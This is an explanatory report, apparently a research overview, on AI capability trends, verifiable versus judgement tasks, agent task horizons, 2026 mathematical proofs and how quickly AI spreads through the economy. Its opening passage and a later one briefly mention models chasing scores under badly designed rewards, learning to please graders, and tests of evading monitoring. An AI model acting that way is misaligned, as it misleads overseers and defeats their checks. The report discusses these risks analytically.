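Kaplan objects that such a limit would ignore gains from reinforcement learning. A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Kaplan also worries that a limit would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores instead of doing what people want, as IT之家 reports. He would rather combine capability scores, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, resident auditors and a waiting period before companies use new models internally.

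Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, add that developers could game the measure. A model that assigns zero probability to the letter Z would have infinite loss on ordinary text but might still be highly capable. They also describe an "overhang", in which researchers keep finding better methods during the freeze and can use them all at once when it ends. If methods improve threefold a year, the first training run after a one-year freeze would start with a threefold advantage even on the same chips.

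They support the limit anyway, because a delay is useful even if developers later make up some of the lost progress. But they think further training may already be enough to turn one of today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher. If so, limiting pretraining alone would not slow progress for long, and developers would also have to restrict reinforcement learning and the search for better methods.

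## Will AI settle into a set of specialised tools?

AI will settle into a set of specialised tools only in a loose sense. It does much better on work that somebody can check than on work that calls for judgement, both in tests and in companies' own records. But checkable work includes medical diagnosis, forecasting and some of the deepest problems in mathematics. AI is also getting better at work that calls for judgement, though from a low base.

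### The argument and its defenders

The case for specialised tools has three premises:

1. Most recent gains come from reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks.
2. Skills learned this way carry over poorly to tasks that nobody can check quickly.
3. Most valuable work is hard to check.

If all three are true, AI will become excellent at programming, mathematics and a few similar fields, and stay ordinary everywhere else. The OECD's "narrow tool" variant describes this outcome.

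Marcus holds something close to this view. He wrote in May that the techniques behind Claude Mythos Preview probably work best in coding and mathematics, where formal verification applies. He credits much of the recent progress to conventional software used alongside the model, such as code interpreters, which helps little when there is nothing definite to compute or check. He also guessed that Mythos would complete under 20% of the jobs on the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of online work, and would bring no meaningful improvement in physical jobs.

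Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, gets to a similar place from different premises. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he argued that an intelligent machine needs a world model, an internal simulation of how things respond to actions, and that making language models bigger will not supply one. In talks he has added an argument about errors. If each token has a probability *e* of taking an answer off course, and the model cannot recover, the chance that an answer of *n* tokens stays correct is:

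$$P = (1 - e)^n$$

With an error rate of 0.1% per token, an answer of 1,000 tokens has a 37% chance of being right, and one of 10,000 tokens has a chance of about 1 in 22,000.

The assumption that the model cannot recover is the weak point, because models that reason do go back and fix mistakes. How well they do it depends on whether they get feedback showing where the mistakes are. Suppose a task has 50 steps and a model gets each one right 95% of the time. Without feedback, it finishes the task correctly 8% of the time. If a checker lets it try each step up to three times, it finishes correctly 99% of the time. The model would therefore look far better at checkable work than at other work, even if its underlying skill were equal in both.

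Others start from economics. Richard Hanania, a commentator who regards AI as a normal technology, prefers market indicators to charts of AI capability and cites Naam's data to show that the charts can mislead.

### Do the gains come from checkable tasks?

For 2024 and 2025, the first premise is mostly right. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) found that reasoning models made their most striking gains where answers are easy to verify. The best score on FrontierMath rose from about 10% to 25% between January and October 2025, largely without bigger training runs. Epoch AI similarly cautions that its evidence of acceleration relies heavily on programming and mathematics.

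Models have also improved on easy-to-verify tasks outside those two fields. Over the same months, scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from more than 100 fields, rose from about 5% to 25%. An Epoch AI survey of benchmarks in 2025 found rapid gains in visual understanding and common-sense reasoning. All of these tests have answer keys, so they cannot measure how well models do on tasks without one.

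The premise fits 2026 less well, because pretraining became a major source of progress again. Pretraining uses text of every kind, so there is no obvious reason for its benefits to be limited to work that can be checked.

### METR's tests of judgement

METR's November task suite is directly relevant to the second premise. Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article describes two of the suite's judgement tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments.

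METR's staff did not consider a single AI-designed evaluation useful, yet METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago. Both can be true if the bar is lower than practical usefulness. A design might be competent, for instance, but measure something METR can already measure. On that reading, models have gone in a year from bad designs to passable ones that METR still doesn't find useful. Nobody can put a doubling time on this improvement, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

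OpenAI's agents show a similar weakness. They succeed on only 29% of tasks that involve building environments for training and evaluating models, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

Models did worse than humans on the philosophical arguments. METR (2026) had already used a test of this kind in September, when it evaluated Opus 5.5 before release. That test comes from *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025), which contains 951 critiques of short arguments, with human ratings of their strength, correctness, clarity and other qualities. A model rates the same critiques and loses points when it ranks two critiques of one argument in the opposite order to the human rater. It loses more points when the human rated them far apart.

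One of the arguments claims to derive an "ought" from an "is", which many philosophers think is impossible. Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline and that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and it concludes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. The human raters gave nearly full marks to a critique that finds a hidden "ought" in the second premise, because calling all her beliefs true endorses her moral beliefs as well. They gave zero or close to it to a critique that finds the "ought" in the first premise, since what Aunt Dahlia believes is a fact about her. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 scored the strength of that second critique at 0.9 out of 1.

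Cooper and colleagues call this a fairly typical failure, in which the model reaches a wrong conclusion without much thought. They also found that letting models reason before answering didn't usually improve their ratings. Reasoning first had greatly improved the models' mathematics, so this is some of the most direct evidence that such gains transfer poorly. But generally more capable models rated arguments better. If stronger base models are the reason, the pretraining gains of 2026 should help with judgement too.

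Weaknesses in the dataset make the comparison with people less clear. Cooper alone rated 946 of the 951 critiques, and some of the ratings are a matter of opinion. Model-written critiques are disproportionately weak, so a model could do well just by recognising their style.

### Nine minutes at Google, 16 at OpenAI

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have both published how often their agents succeed at real tasks from their own staff, grouped by how long the work would take a person. From these records, Naam estimated that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolations from benchmarks give roughly six hours for Google and nine for OpenAI, which Naam found to be 41 and 33 times too long. The 16-minute estimate already includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for failures of the agents' tools.

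METR's curve shows roughly how such a figure comes about. The table shows the curve fitted to the two success rates OpenAI published for long tasks, with tasks of two to four hours treated as 2.8 hours long and tasks of four to eight hours as 5.7 hours long.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
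| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The last row extrapolates to well below the length of the tasks it is based on, so its match with Naam's figure is partly luck. The last two rows show that the 50% horizon more than doubled in seven months while the 80% horizon barely moved. OpenAI's agents seem to have got better at long tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones, which fits Naam's finding that the 80% figure grew slowly from June to October.

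These figures are not entirely comparable with benchmarks, because METR's testers are new to the project and a specialist who knows the field might finish up to ten times sooner. If so, one hour of work at OpenAI could count as ten on METR's scale. Dividing Naam's ratios by ten reduces them to about three and four. With task length doubling every four months, real work would then lag behind benchmarks by seven or eight months, compared with about 20 months without the correction.

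Staff also choose which tasks to give agents, and OpenAI warned that changes in those choices may account for part of the improvement, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026). The measured improvement would understate real progress if people give agents harder work as the agents improve, and overstate it if people learn which jobs to keep for themselves. METR times people on many of its tasks, while OpenAI's task lengths are estimates.

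Naam's ratios are therefore too uncertain to show that benchmarks overstate models' ability to do real work by a factor of 30 or 40. Benchmarks very probably do overstate it, though, because OpenAI itself reports that its models do worse on employees' tasks than on METR's original suite.

### Which tasks do the agents fail?

Verifiability alone doesn't explain which tasks OpenAI's agents do well. If it did, they would do best at writing code and worst at work with no right answer. They succeed on 79% of assignments to monitor training runs but only 25% of those to write code for inference systems, the software that runs finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also reports rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

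Inference code has about as clear a test as any work, since it either runs fast and correctly or it doesn't. Some of the difference probably comes from standards, because a decent summary of an experiment counts as a success, while code for a live system has to be right in every detail. The tasks in each category may also differ in length. Even so, a test is not much use to an agent if running it takes a large cluster and a week of somebody's time.

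Length isn't a reliable guide to difficulty either. METR (2026) notes that on SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no link between a job's price and a model's chance of completing it. Newer models can also be worse at some things. In *AI #197*, Zvi Mowshowitz judged GPT-6.2 Astra more intelligent but less useful in many ways, and mostly kept using Claude Opus 5.5. That is one user's impression, but capability scores can miss such differences.

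### Screens, kitchens and streets

Some things that people find easy remain hard for AI. By METR's methods, time horizons in mathematics are similar to those in software, but horizons for using a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models perceive images poorly. METR estimates Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

These failures don't fit the argument from verifiability, because anyone can see whether the coffee is made. The difficulty with physical work is that practice is slow and mistakes can break things. A model can attempt a million sums overnight and learn from each result, while a robot has to make each cup of coffee in real time. Simulations help, but they leave out some of what goes wrong in real kitchens.

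Driverless cars show that a specialised tool can become excellent through slow practice. Google started its driverless car project in 2009. Seventeen years later its successor, Waymo, gives more than half a million rides a week. By the company's own analysis, its cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Unusual situations are still the hardest part. Road works are familiar to human drivers, but any particular arrangement of cones and signs is rare, and a system trained on past driving may have seen nothing like it. Waymo took far longer to get this good than chatbots took to learn programming.

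### Results outside coding and mathematics

The best evidence against narrow specialisation comes from fields where the answer exists but takes skill or time to find. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori et al., 2025) tested Microsoft's MAI-DxO, a program that directs general-purpose language models through a diagnosis, on hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. Each case revealed a finding only when someone asked the right question or ordered the right test. At its most accurate setting, MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed about 85% of cases, against about 20% for experienced physicians.

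That gap overstates the system's advantage, because the physicians worked without reference materials and hard published cases favour a program trained on far more text than a doctor could read. A simulated patient also answers every question clearly and never needs a physical examination, so the study tests diagnostic reasoning, which is only one part of a doctor's job.

Forecasting is further from mathematics, since nobody can check a prediction until the event happens. Language models were already fairly good at it in 2024. *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi et al., 2024) describes a system in which a general-purpose model searches for news, weighs what it finds and gives a probability. On questions that forecasting platforms posted after the model's training data ended, the system favoured the correct outcome 71.5% of the time, against 77% for the combined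 forecasts of the platforms' users. Forecasters have to weigh weak and conflicting evidence, so this result is hard to reconcile with the idea that language models have no judgement.

Language models have also become good at persuading people. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

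Weather forecasting is often cited alongside these results, but it supports the opposite conclusion, that AI will settle into specialised tools. Google DeepMind's hurricane model only forecasts weather. Its three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day ones, according to AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026).

Good performance therefore extends well beyond coding and mathematics. In each case, though, someone can eventually score the result using a confirmed diagnosis, a later event, a donation or the path of a storm. None of the studies tests work where experts disagree about what a good result would be.

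### What do the proofs of 2026 count for?

Both sides can cite the mathematics of 2026 as evidence. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's AI, Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. They wrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day.

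OpenAI had similar successes. An internal model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI's research organization runs 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every one workday*. In October the company released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating the standard approximate methods is intractable. The company also proved that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions.

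A sceptic can point out that no field is easier to verify than mathematics. Lean rejects every wrong step immediately and with very little computation, so a model can try enormous numbers of ideas and keep the few that work. Almost no other kind of work has such a check. Alpöge also guided the approach to the Riemann hypothesis, though he has said that Claude outpaced him towards the end.

But Lean can confirm only that a step is valid, and a valid step may lead nowhere. To settle a question that mathematicians had failed to settle for 167 years, a model needs the judgement to pick out promising lines of attack long before any checker can confirm them. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, quotes Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, as saying that the proof uses a completely new construction. Training that rewards right answers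 can evidently produce a sense of which ideas are worth pursuing, at least within the same field.

This rules out a strong version of the second premise, in which practice on short problems teaches a model only to solve short problems. It does not show whether the skill carries over from mathematics to, say, business strategy.

The proofs also had shortcomings, only some of which a computer can check for. The first Lean version of the Riemann proof ran to 17.4 million lines, far more than anyone could read. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic has since used Claude to cut it to 76,000. A computer can check brevity as well as correctness, but it cannot check whether an explanation is clear, and Mowshowitz finds AI still remarkably bad at writing. The outside experts who accepted the Yang–Mills proof complained that it did not properly credit the earlier human work it rests on,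 an omission that a proof checker cannot detect.

### What can "niche" still mean?

The third premise, that most valuable work is hard to check, is more accurate for whole jobs than for the tasks within them. Most jobs mix checkable and uncheckable work. A lawyer can check whether a cited case exists but not whether advising a client to settle was wise. An engineer can check whether a bridge design meets the building code but not whether the town needed a bridge.

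The share of a job that is checkable limits how much AI can add while people do the rest. If half of the job is checkable and AI does that half instantly, a worker can get at most twice as much done. If 80% is checkable, the limit is five times as much. Those are large gains, but every job would still need a person.

Imperfect tools can still be very valuable. OpenAI's agents fail more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks they attempt. Yet when the company asked its researchers what they would trade to keep the agents for three months, the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. The question was hypothetical and the respondents build AI for a living, so the figure measures enthusiasm more than output.

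Experts can also make more work checkable by grading what computers can't. Raters needed about five to 15 minutes for each short critique in the philosophy dataset. At ten minutes each, a million grades would take about 167,000 hours and cost about $17 million at $100 an hour, which a leading AI company could easily afford. The larger obstacles are that experts disagree and that a model trained on their grades may learn to please them instead of being right. For a company's strategy or a new line of research, it also takes years to find out whether the work was good.

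A "niche" in AI used to mean a single field, such as chess or speech recognition, with its own program. That meaning no longer fits models that write software, diagnose patients and forecast elections. Mowshowitz argues that anyone who says AI will do only a fixed list of things starts from a bad premise, and the evidence from 2026 supports him.

A more defensible version of the specialised-tool view is that AI is strong at tasks where attempts take few resources and success shows quickly, whatever the field, and weaker where either condition is missing. Most occupations would then include both tasks that AI does well and tasks that it does less well, and the first group would grow whenever somebody found a faster way to tell good work from bad. METR's evaluation-design task would be a good test of this version. If models start producing designs that METR's staff want to use, without having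 trained on large numbers of expert grades, then even this version is too restrictive.

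## How quickly is AI spreading through the economy?

Individuals have taken up AI faster than they took up the personal computer or the internet. Firms are slower, and those that use AI mostly confine it to a few parts of the business. National productivity figures show no clear effect yet. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted roughly this pattern in 2025, but an economy could look much the same just before a surge in growth.

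### The argument for slow change

Kapoor and Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, compare AI to electricity and the internet and expect it to transform the economy over decades. They call AI "normal" because they expect it to change society as earlier general-purpose technologies did, with firms, habits and laws adjusting slowly.

Their argument starts from a standard theory of how technologies spread. Invention comes first, then innovation, which turns the invention into products, then diffusion. Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a World Bank talk based on the essay, splits diffusion in two:

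| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
| Innovation | An AI code editor | Trials with and without the product | Products must be reliable as well as capable |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Users need time to learn, and some uses are risky |
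| Adaptation | Products tailored to each person | Economic statistics | Organisations, laws and norms have to change |

Benchmarks cover only the first stage, which is what a model can do. A model can pass the bar exam, but a lawyer's daily work is different. A law firm also needs a product that rarely invents cases and staff who know when to check its output.

Slow adoption can also hold back innovation. Narayanan argues that AI has learned what it can from the internet and now has to learn by doing real work. Developers can't gather that experience until customers use their products, and customers are reluctant to use them while they make serious mistakes. The program AlphaZero could learn chess in hours by playing against itself because its mistakes, unlike a driverless car's, harmed no one.

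### How factories switched from steam to electricity

Electricity probably first drove factory machinery in 1883, a year after Thomas Edison began selling it (Devine, 1983, *From Shafts to Wires*). Around 1900, steam engines supplied about 80% of the power for machines. Electricity had overtaken steam by 1920 and supplied about 78% of it in 1929.

Steam was cheaper for large plants in the early years, which explains part of the delay. But the first motors also changed little. In a steam-powered factory, the engine turned a long shaft under the ceiling, and belts ran from the shaft to each machine. Owners replaced the engine with a motor and kept the rest. In one Connecticut mill, a single motor drove 1,200 looms. The shafts still turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and the machines still had to stand in rows beneath them.

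Roots of Progress' *Big tech transitions are slow* explains that the big gains from electricity came when each machine had its own motor, which meant redesigning the whole factory. Devine reports that manufacturing output per hour grew 1.3% a year before 1919 and 3.1% a year afterwards. His figures imply 5.6% a year during the 1920s. Some older plants kept their shared drive shafts until the 1960s.

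In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David used this episode to explain why computers had done so little for measured productivity. American productivity growth picked up a few years later. DeLong, in *MAMLM as a General Purpose Technology*, sums up David's finding as a delay of nearly half a century while factories reorganised.

The analogy supports a long delay but doesn't show when it will end. In factories, the surge began in 1919, 36 years after the first motor. The computer boom began around 1995, 14 years after the IBM PC went on sale in 1981. The same delays after ChatGPT's release would end in 2058 and 2036. Paul Krugman adds that the information technology boom faded disappointingly early, and thinks that deserves as much weight as electrification.

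### Slow diffusion is not a plateau

Interest in the essay "AI as Normal Technology" surged after GPT-5 disappointed many people in August 2025. In their newsletter of the same name, Narayanan and Kapoor responded that readers persuaded by that disappointment might not understand the thesis. It predicts that AI will affect society slowly even if capability keeps rising fast, so neither one disappointing model nor a sudden breakthrough is evidence about whether it is right. The rapid progress of 2026 therefore doesn't count against it.

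They even count GPT-5 as a success, because it was a better product. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered reasoning models, fewer than 1% of its users tried one on any given day. GPT-5 switched to reasoning automatically when a question needed it, and use rose sharply. The example supports their distinction between models and products, but it also shows that one design decision can remove an obstacle to adoption almost immediately, which fits poorly with their theory that AI will take decades to spread.

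Some of their side predictions do concern capability, and recent evidence has weakened those. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. A 2026 critique, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, says these predictions are already wrong or soon will be. For forecasting, that is slightly premature. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) reports a statistical tie between ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots, although the professionals were far ahead in spring 2025. On persuasion, AI has beaten professional canvassers at raising donations, but giving to charity isn't clearly against the donor's interests.

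### Does software spread faster than machinery?

Anyone with a phone can open a chatbot, whereas a factory owner switching to electricity in 1900 had to buy motors and eventually rebuild the factory. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* concludes that people are adopting AI faster than most technologies in history. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* estimates that generative AI, which produces text or images, reached nearly 53% of the population within three years.

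Narayanan and Kapoor reply that access is not the same as use. A survey in August 2024 found that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. They also pointed out that ChatGPT's early growth soon slowed, with users only doubling from 100 million to 200 million over the next year. That point is much weaker now, because ChatGPT's audience has since grown sixfold.

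Hours of use may be the wrong measure. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, points out that the average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon. The group, best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI soon takes over its own development, argues that the most aggressive adopters determine how fast a technology spreads, and that Narayanan and Kapoor look mainly at the most cautious ones.

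The two sides disagree even about how much doctors use AI now. AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Differences in wording and in who answered probably explain most of the gap. Neither figure measures how often AI changed a patient's treatment.

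### Can AI help install itself?

Older medical software needed a hospital's approval, millions of dollars and training sessions, but a doctor can type a treatment plan into a chatbot and ask what is missing. AI Futures Project considers AI abnormal partly because this ease of use lets people bypass their institutions.

In some firms, staff seem to have started using AI before management did. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which draws on a US Census Bureau survey, reports that workers used AI for their own tasks in 23% of firms around the end of 2025, while only 18% of firms used it in a business function such as marketing or IT.

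But the first electric motors were easy to install too, because they left the factory as it was. A chatbot that drafts emails inside an unchanged organisation may be the modern equivalent. For larger gains, AI would have to help reorganise the workplace. The AI Futures Project expects this to happen eventually, and suggests that superintelligent systems could influence bureaucracies to cut red tape.

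Narayanan and Kapoor answer that many of the obstacles lie outside any one organisation. American air traffic control still runs on mid-20th-century technology, despite the obvious drawbacks. In a lawsuit, both sides can use AI to produce more and better arguments, which leaves neither better off. Cleverer advice would do little about either problem. It would help more in firms that are free to reorganise, and new firms have no existing structure to change.

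### What if AI companies don't have to wait?

The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra raises a more serious objection in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a published debate with Narayanan. AI companies might spend several years using AI mostly for AI research. Everyone else would see little change, then face a far more capable system with little warning. In that case, low adoption figures would be falsely reassuring.

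Cotra adds that AI would not replace every job until the most conservative profession adopted it, but the first explosive consequences could come from the fastest adopters. AI companies are lightly regulated and skilled at using AI, so the usual barriers to adoption hardly apply to them.

Narayanan replied that whatever happens inside AI companies, the effect on the rest of the world will be gradual. Drug trials and changes in the law, for example, take time no matter how capable the AI is. He said he would substantially change his mind if internal records showed AI systems working at the level of team leaders, making procurement decisions and moving large sums of money. OpenAI's agents still fail too many research tasks to come close to that. He and Kapoor concede in their newsletter that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

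AI may also come to depend less on learning from real work. AI Futures Project argues that driverless cars took decades because current AI needs so much data, whereas teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and that future AI might need less. Narayanan agrees that if training on games and simulations carried over well to messy tasks, that would be strong evidence against his speed limit.

The two camps disagree less about the economy than their papers' titles suggest. *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that its opponents are probably closer to right than wrong in expecting the labour market to still be recognisable in 2035. But it argues that slow change would not make AI normal, because a slow transformation can still be unprecedented.

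### Who uses AI in late 2026?

About a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). Among computing and publishing firms, the share is above 60%. The overall share was 18% at the end of 2025, so at this pace half of businesses would use AI by about 2030.

The survey counts a firm as a user whether AI runs its customer service or writes one advertisement a month. It also gives a corner shop the same weight as a bank. The 18% of firms that used AI at the end of 2025 employed 32% of workers, because large firms adopt it more often. Most of these firms (57%) used AI in three or fewer business functions.

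Surveying workers gives a higher figure. In the third quarter of 2026, 53% of US employees told Gallup they used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily (*How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, 2026). The survey can't show whether daily users get more done.

Personal use is even more common. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* found that self-reported use in the United States, at work or at home, was 62% in May 2026. The true figure could be higher because people may forget the AI built into other software, such as autocomplete.

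ChatGPT is the most popular AI product. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) gives the company 1.2 billion weekly users, about 50% more than ChatGPT alone had in late 2025. Growth was much faster before late 2025, but it has to slow once a product has reached a large share of the people online. Google's Gemini app passed a billion monthly users in October, according to PPC Land's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn, Alphabet says* (2026). The two totals can't be added, because many people use both companies' products, or compared directly, because a monthly count includes more occasional users than a weekly one. Neither total shows what people use the products for.

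### Does AI show up in profits or productivity?

In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), 37% of companies reported that AI had some effect on their operating profit, the same share as before. This figure includes tiny effects as well as large ones and relies on managers' judgement of what caused them. It can also miss benefits. If every accountancy firm uses AI to halve the time an audit takes and competition halves the price, clients gain but the firms' profits may not change.

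Productivity statistics avoid that problem by covering the whole economy. Output per hour in American businesses outside farming was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year before, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026). That growth rate is at the low end of the range for the past two years and close to the average since the 1940s. It can't isolate AI's effect, because productivity also changes with demand, investment and the mix of industries.

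Economic growth is an even worse guide, because building a data centre adds to economic output even if nobody uses it. The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the same quarter, and Axios attributes part of the latest upward revision to investment in AI (*U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, 2026).

Jobs have not changed as fast as some experts expected either. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Thompson (2026) reports in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* that, ten years later, radiologists' employment and wages are still rising. Narayanan points out that nobody has identified an ability that explains this, and suggests that a job may be more than a set of tasks.

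### The productivity J-curve

Ordinary productivity figures could also hide the start of a boom. *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, explains that firms have to redesign processes and retrain staff to benefit from a new technology. The statistics include the hours this takes but mostly leave out the resulting improvement in how the firm is organised. Measured productivity therefore follows a J-shaped curve, falling at first and then rising once the new organisation starts to increase output.

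Suppose a firm has 100 employees who each produce $100,000 of goods a year. It takes ten of them off production for a year to reorganise the work around AI. The other 90 produce $9 million, so measured output per employee falls 10%, to $90,000, although nobody has become worse at the job. The next year all 100 work in production and produce $120,000 each. Measured output per employee rises 33%, but the lasting gain is 20%.

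If the ten employees had spent the year on AI pilots that led nowhere, measured output would also have been $90,000, so we can't tell from the first year's figure alone which kind of firm it is. Likewise, weak productivity growth across a whole economy is consistent with both slow diffusion and a coming surge.

Electrification followed a similar pattern. In Devine's figures, manufacturing output per unit of capital halved between 1879 and 1919, then rose by half in ten years. Other things changed in those decades too, so neither the fall nor the rise was due to electricity alone.

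The best way to tell the two explanations apart early is to check how much firms have reorganised around AI. So far, they haven't reorganised much. Most adopters in the Census survey used AI in only a few functions, which is more like attaching a motor to a factory's old shaft than redesigning the factory. For now, that favours slow diffusion as the explanation, although many firms could be reorganising within those few functions.

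### A low estimate from 2024

The economist Daron Acemoglu made one of the best-known early estimates in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He calculated that AI would raise total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labour and capital combined, by no more than about 0.66% over ten years. AI could affect about 20% of work by value, and firms could profitably automate 23% of that within the decade. This gives 4.6% of all work, where he expected costs to fall by about 14%:

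$$0.20 \times 0.23 \times 0.144 \approx 0.0066$$

Acemoglu's estimate now looks low, because its inputs describe early chatbots and AI has become much more capable since. The August 2024 survey of working hours already implied a gain in labour productivity of 0.125% to 0.875%, though that range depends on an assumption about how much time AI saves. Stanford HAI estimates that by early 2026 Americans were getting $172 billion a year more in value from generative AI than they paid for it. Most of that value doesn't count as economic output, so it would not appear in Acemoglu's measure even if Stanford HAI's figure is right.

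A productivity gain of 0.66% over ten years would be too small to identify in national statistics. It amounts to less than 0.07 percentage points a year, and productivity growth often moves by a whole point for unrelated reasons.

Acemoglu also counted only savings on existing tasks. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, compare inventions that bring only these savings to the light bulb, which raised growth until everyone had one. They think generative AI could also resemble the dynamo, which prompted further inventions across many industries, and the microscope, which made research more productive. Those two kinds of technology affect growth for much longer.

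### Why capability can race ahead of the economy

The 2024 survey's two ranges differ by a factor of four, so its productivity estimate assumes that AI saves 25% of the time wherever people use it. The same calculation works for other values. If AI is used for a share *s* of working hours and saves a fraction *v* of that time, output per hour rises by:

$$\frac{1}{1 - s v} - 1$$

| Share of working hours | AI saves 25% of the time | AI saves 50% | AI does the work instantly |
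|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | 0.9% | 1.8% | 3.6% |
| 10% | 2.6% | 5.3% | 11% |
| 30% | 8.1% | 18% | 43% |

Better AI moves the economy to the right in this table, and wider use moves it down. A perfect system used for 3.5% of working hours adds less than half as much as a mediocre one used for 30%. In practice, better AI also encourages wider use, but people still have to change how they work.

If the share of work hours that involve AI rose from 3.5% to 10% over five years, and AI halved the time that work takes, output per hour would rise by about 3.5%, or 0.7 percentage points a year. That would lift productivity growth from about 2% to nearly 3%, which is large by historical standards but not explosive. If the length of tasks AI can complete kept doubling every four months, that length would grow about 33,000-fold over the same five years.

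The calculation covers only time saved on work that people already do. AI systems that did extra research on their own would add to output even if nobody else changed how they worked, and AI companies could use them long before most offices had reorganised.

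## Why did AI stall in the past?

AI has been through two "winters", periods when funding and interest collapsed. In both, methods that worked on small or narrow problems failed on larger ones, and sponsors who had been made grand promises withdrew their funding. Today's models are less likely to fail in that way, because they improve with more computing power and can do many kinds of work. But the second winter is still a warning that paying customers don't guarantee a company's survival, since the AI companies of the 1980s had plenty of them shortly before they collapsed.

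### Machine translation and the ALPAC report

On 7 January 1954, IBM and Georgetown University demonstrated a computer translating Russian sentences into English. IBM (1954) called the result an unqualified success, and the Georgetown scholar Leon Dostert predicted working electronic translation in five years, perhaps three. The program had only 250 words and six grammar rules (Hutchins, 2004, *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954*).

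Ten years later, translation programs did worse on ordinary text than the demonstration had on selected sentences. ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966), by a committee advising the American agencies that paid for the research, prints four programs' translations of a Russian article on space biology. In a list of seeds, one program translated a word as "onion/bow" because the Russian word can mean either. Another translated the Russian term for guinea pigs as "maritime piglets". A human translator knows that a list of seeds would include onions rather than bows, but researchers had no good way to give a computer that kind of knowledge.

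People who read one program's raw translations of physics texts were 21% slower than readers of a human translation, and their comprehension was 29% lower. When the Georgetown project had people correct machine output in 1962, the work took slightly longer and cost more than ordinary translation. The government also had more translators available than it had work for. ALPAC concluded that there was no immediate prospect of useful machine translation, and its chairman proposed spending $2.5 million to $3 million a year on basic research into computers and language instead.

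ALPAC estimated that the government had spent about $20 million on machine translation and related subjects over ten years. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, thinks $12–13 million is more accurate, because the total included computer equipment and the committee's own costs. After ALPAC's report, substantial American funding stopped for about twenty years. ALPAC was not solely to blame, as the Georgetown project had already lost its funding in 1963.

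### Why faster computers didn't help

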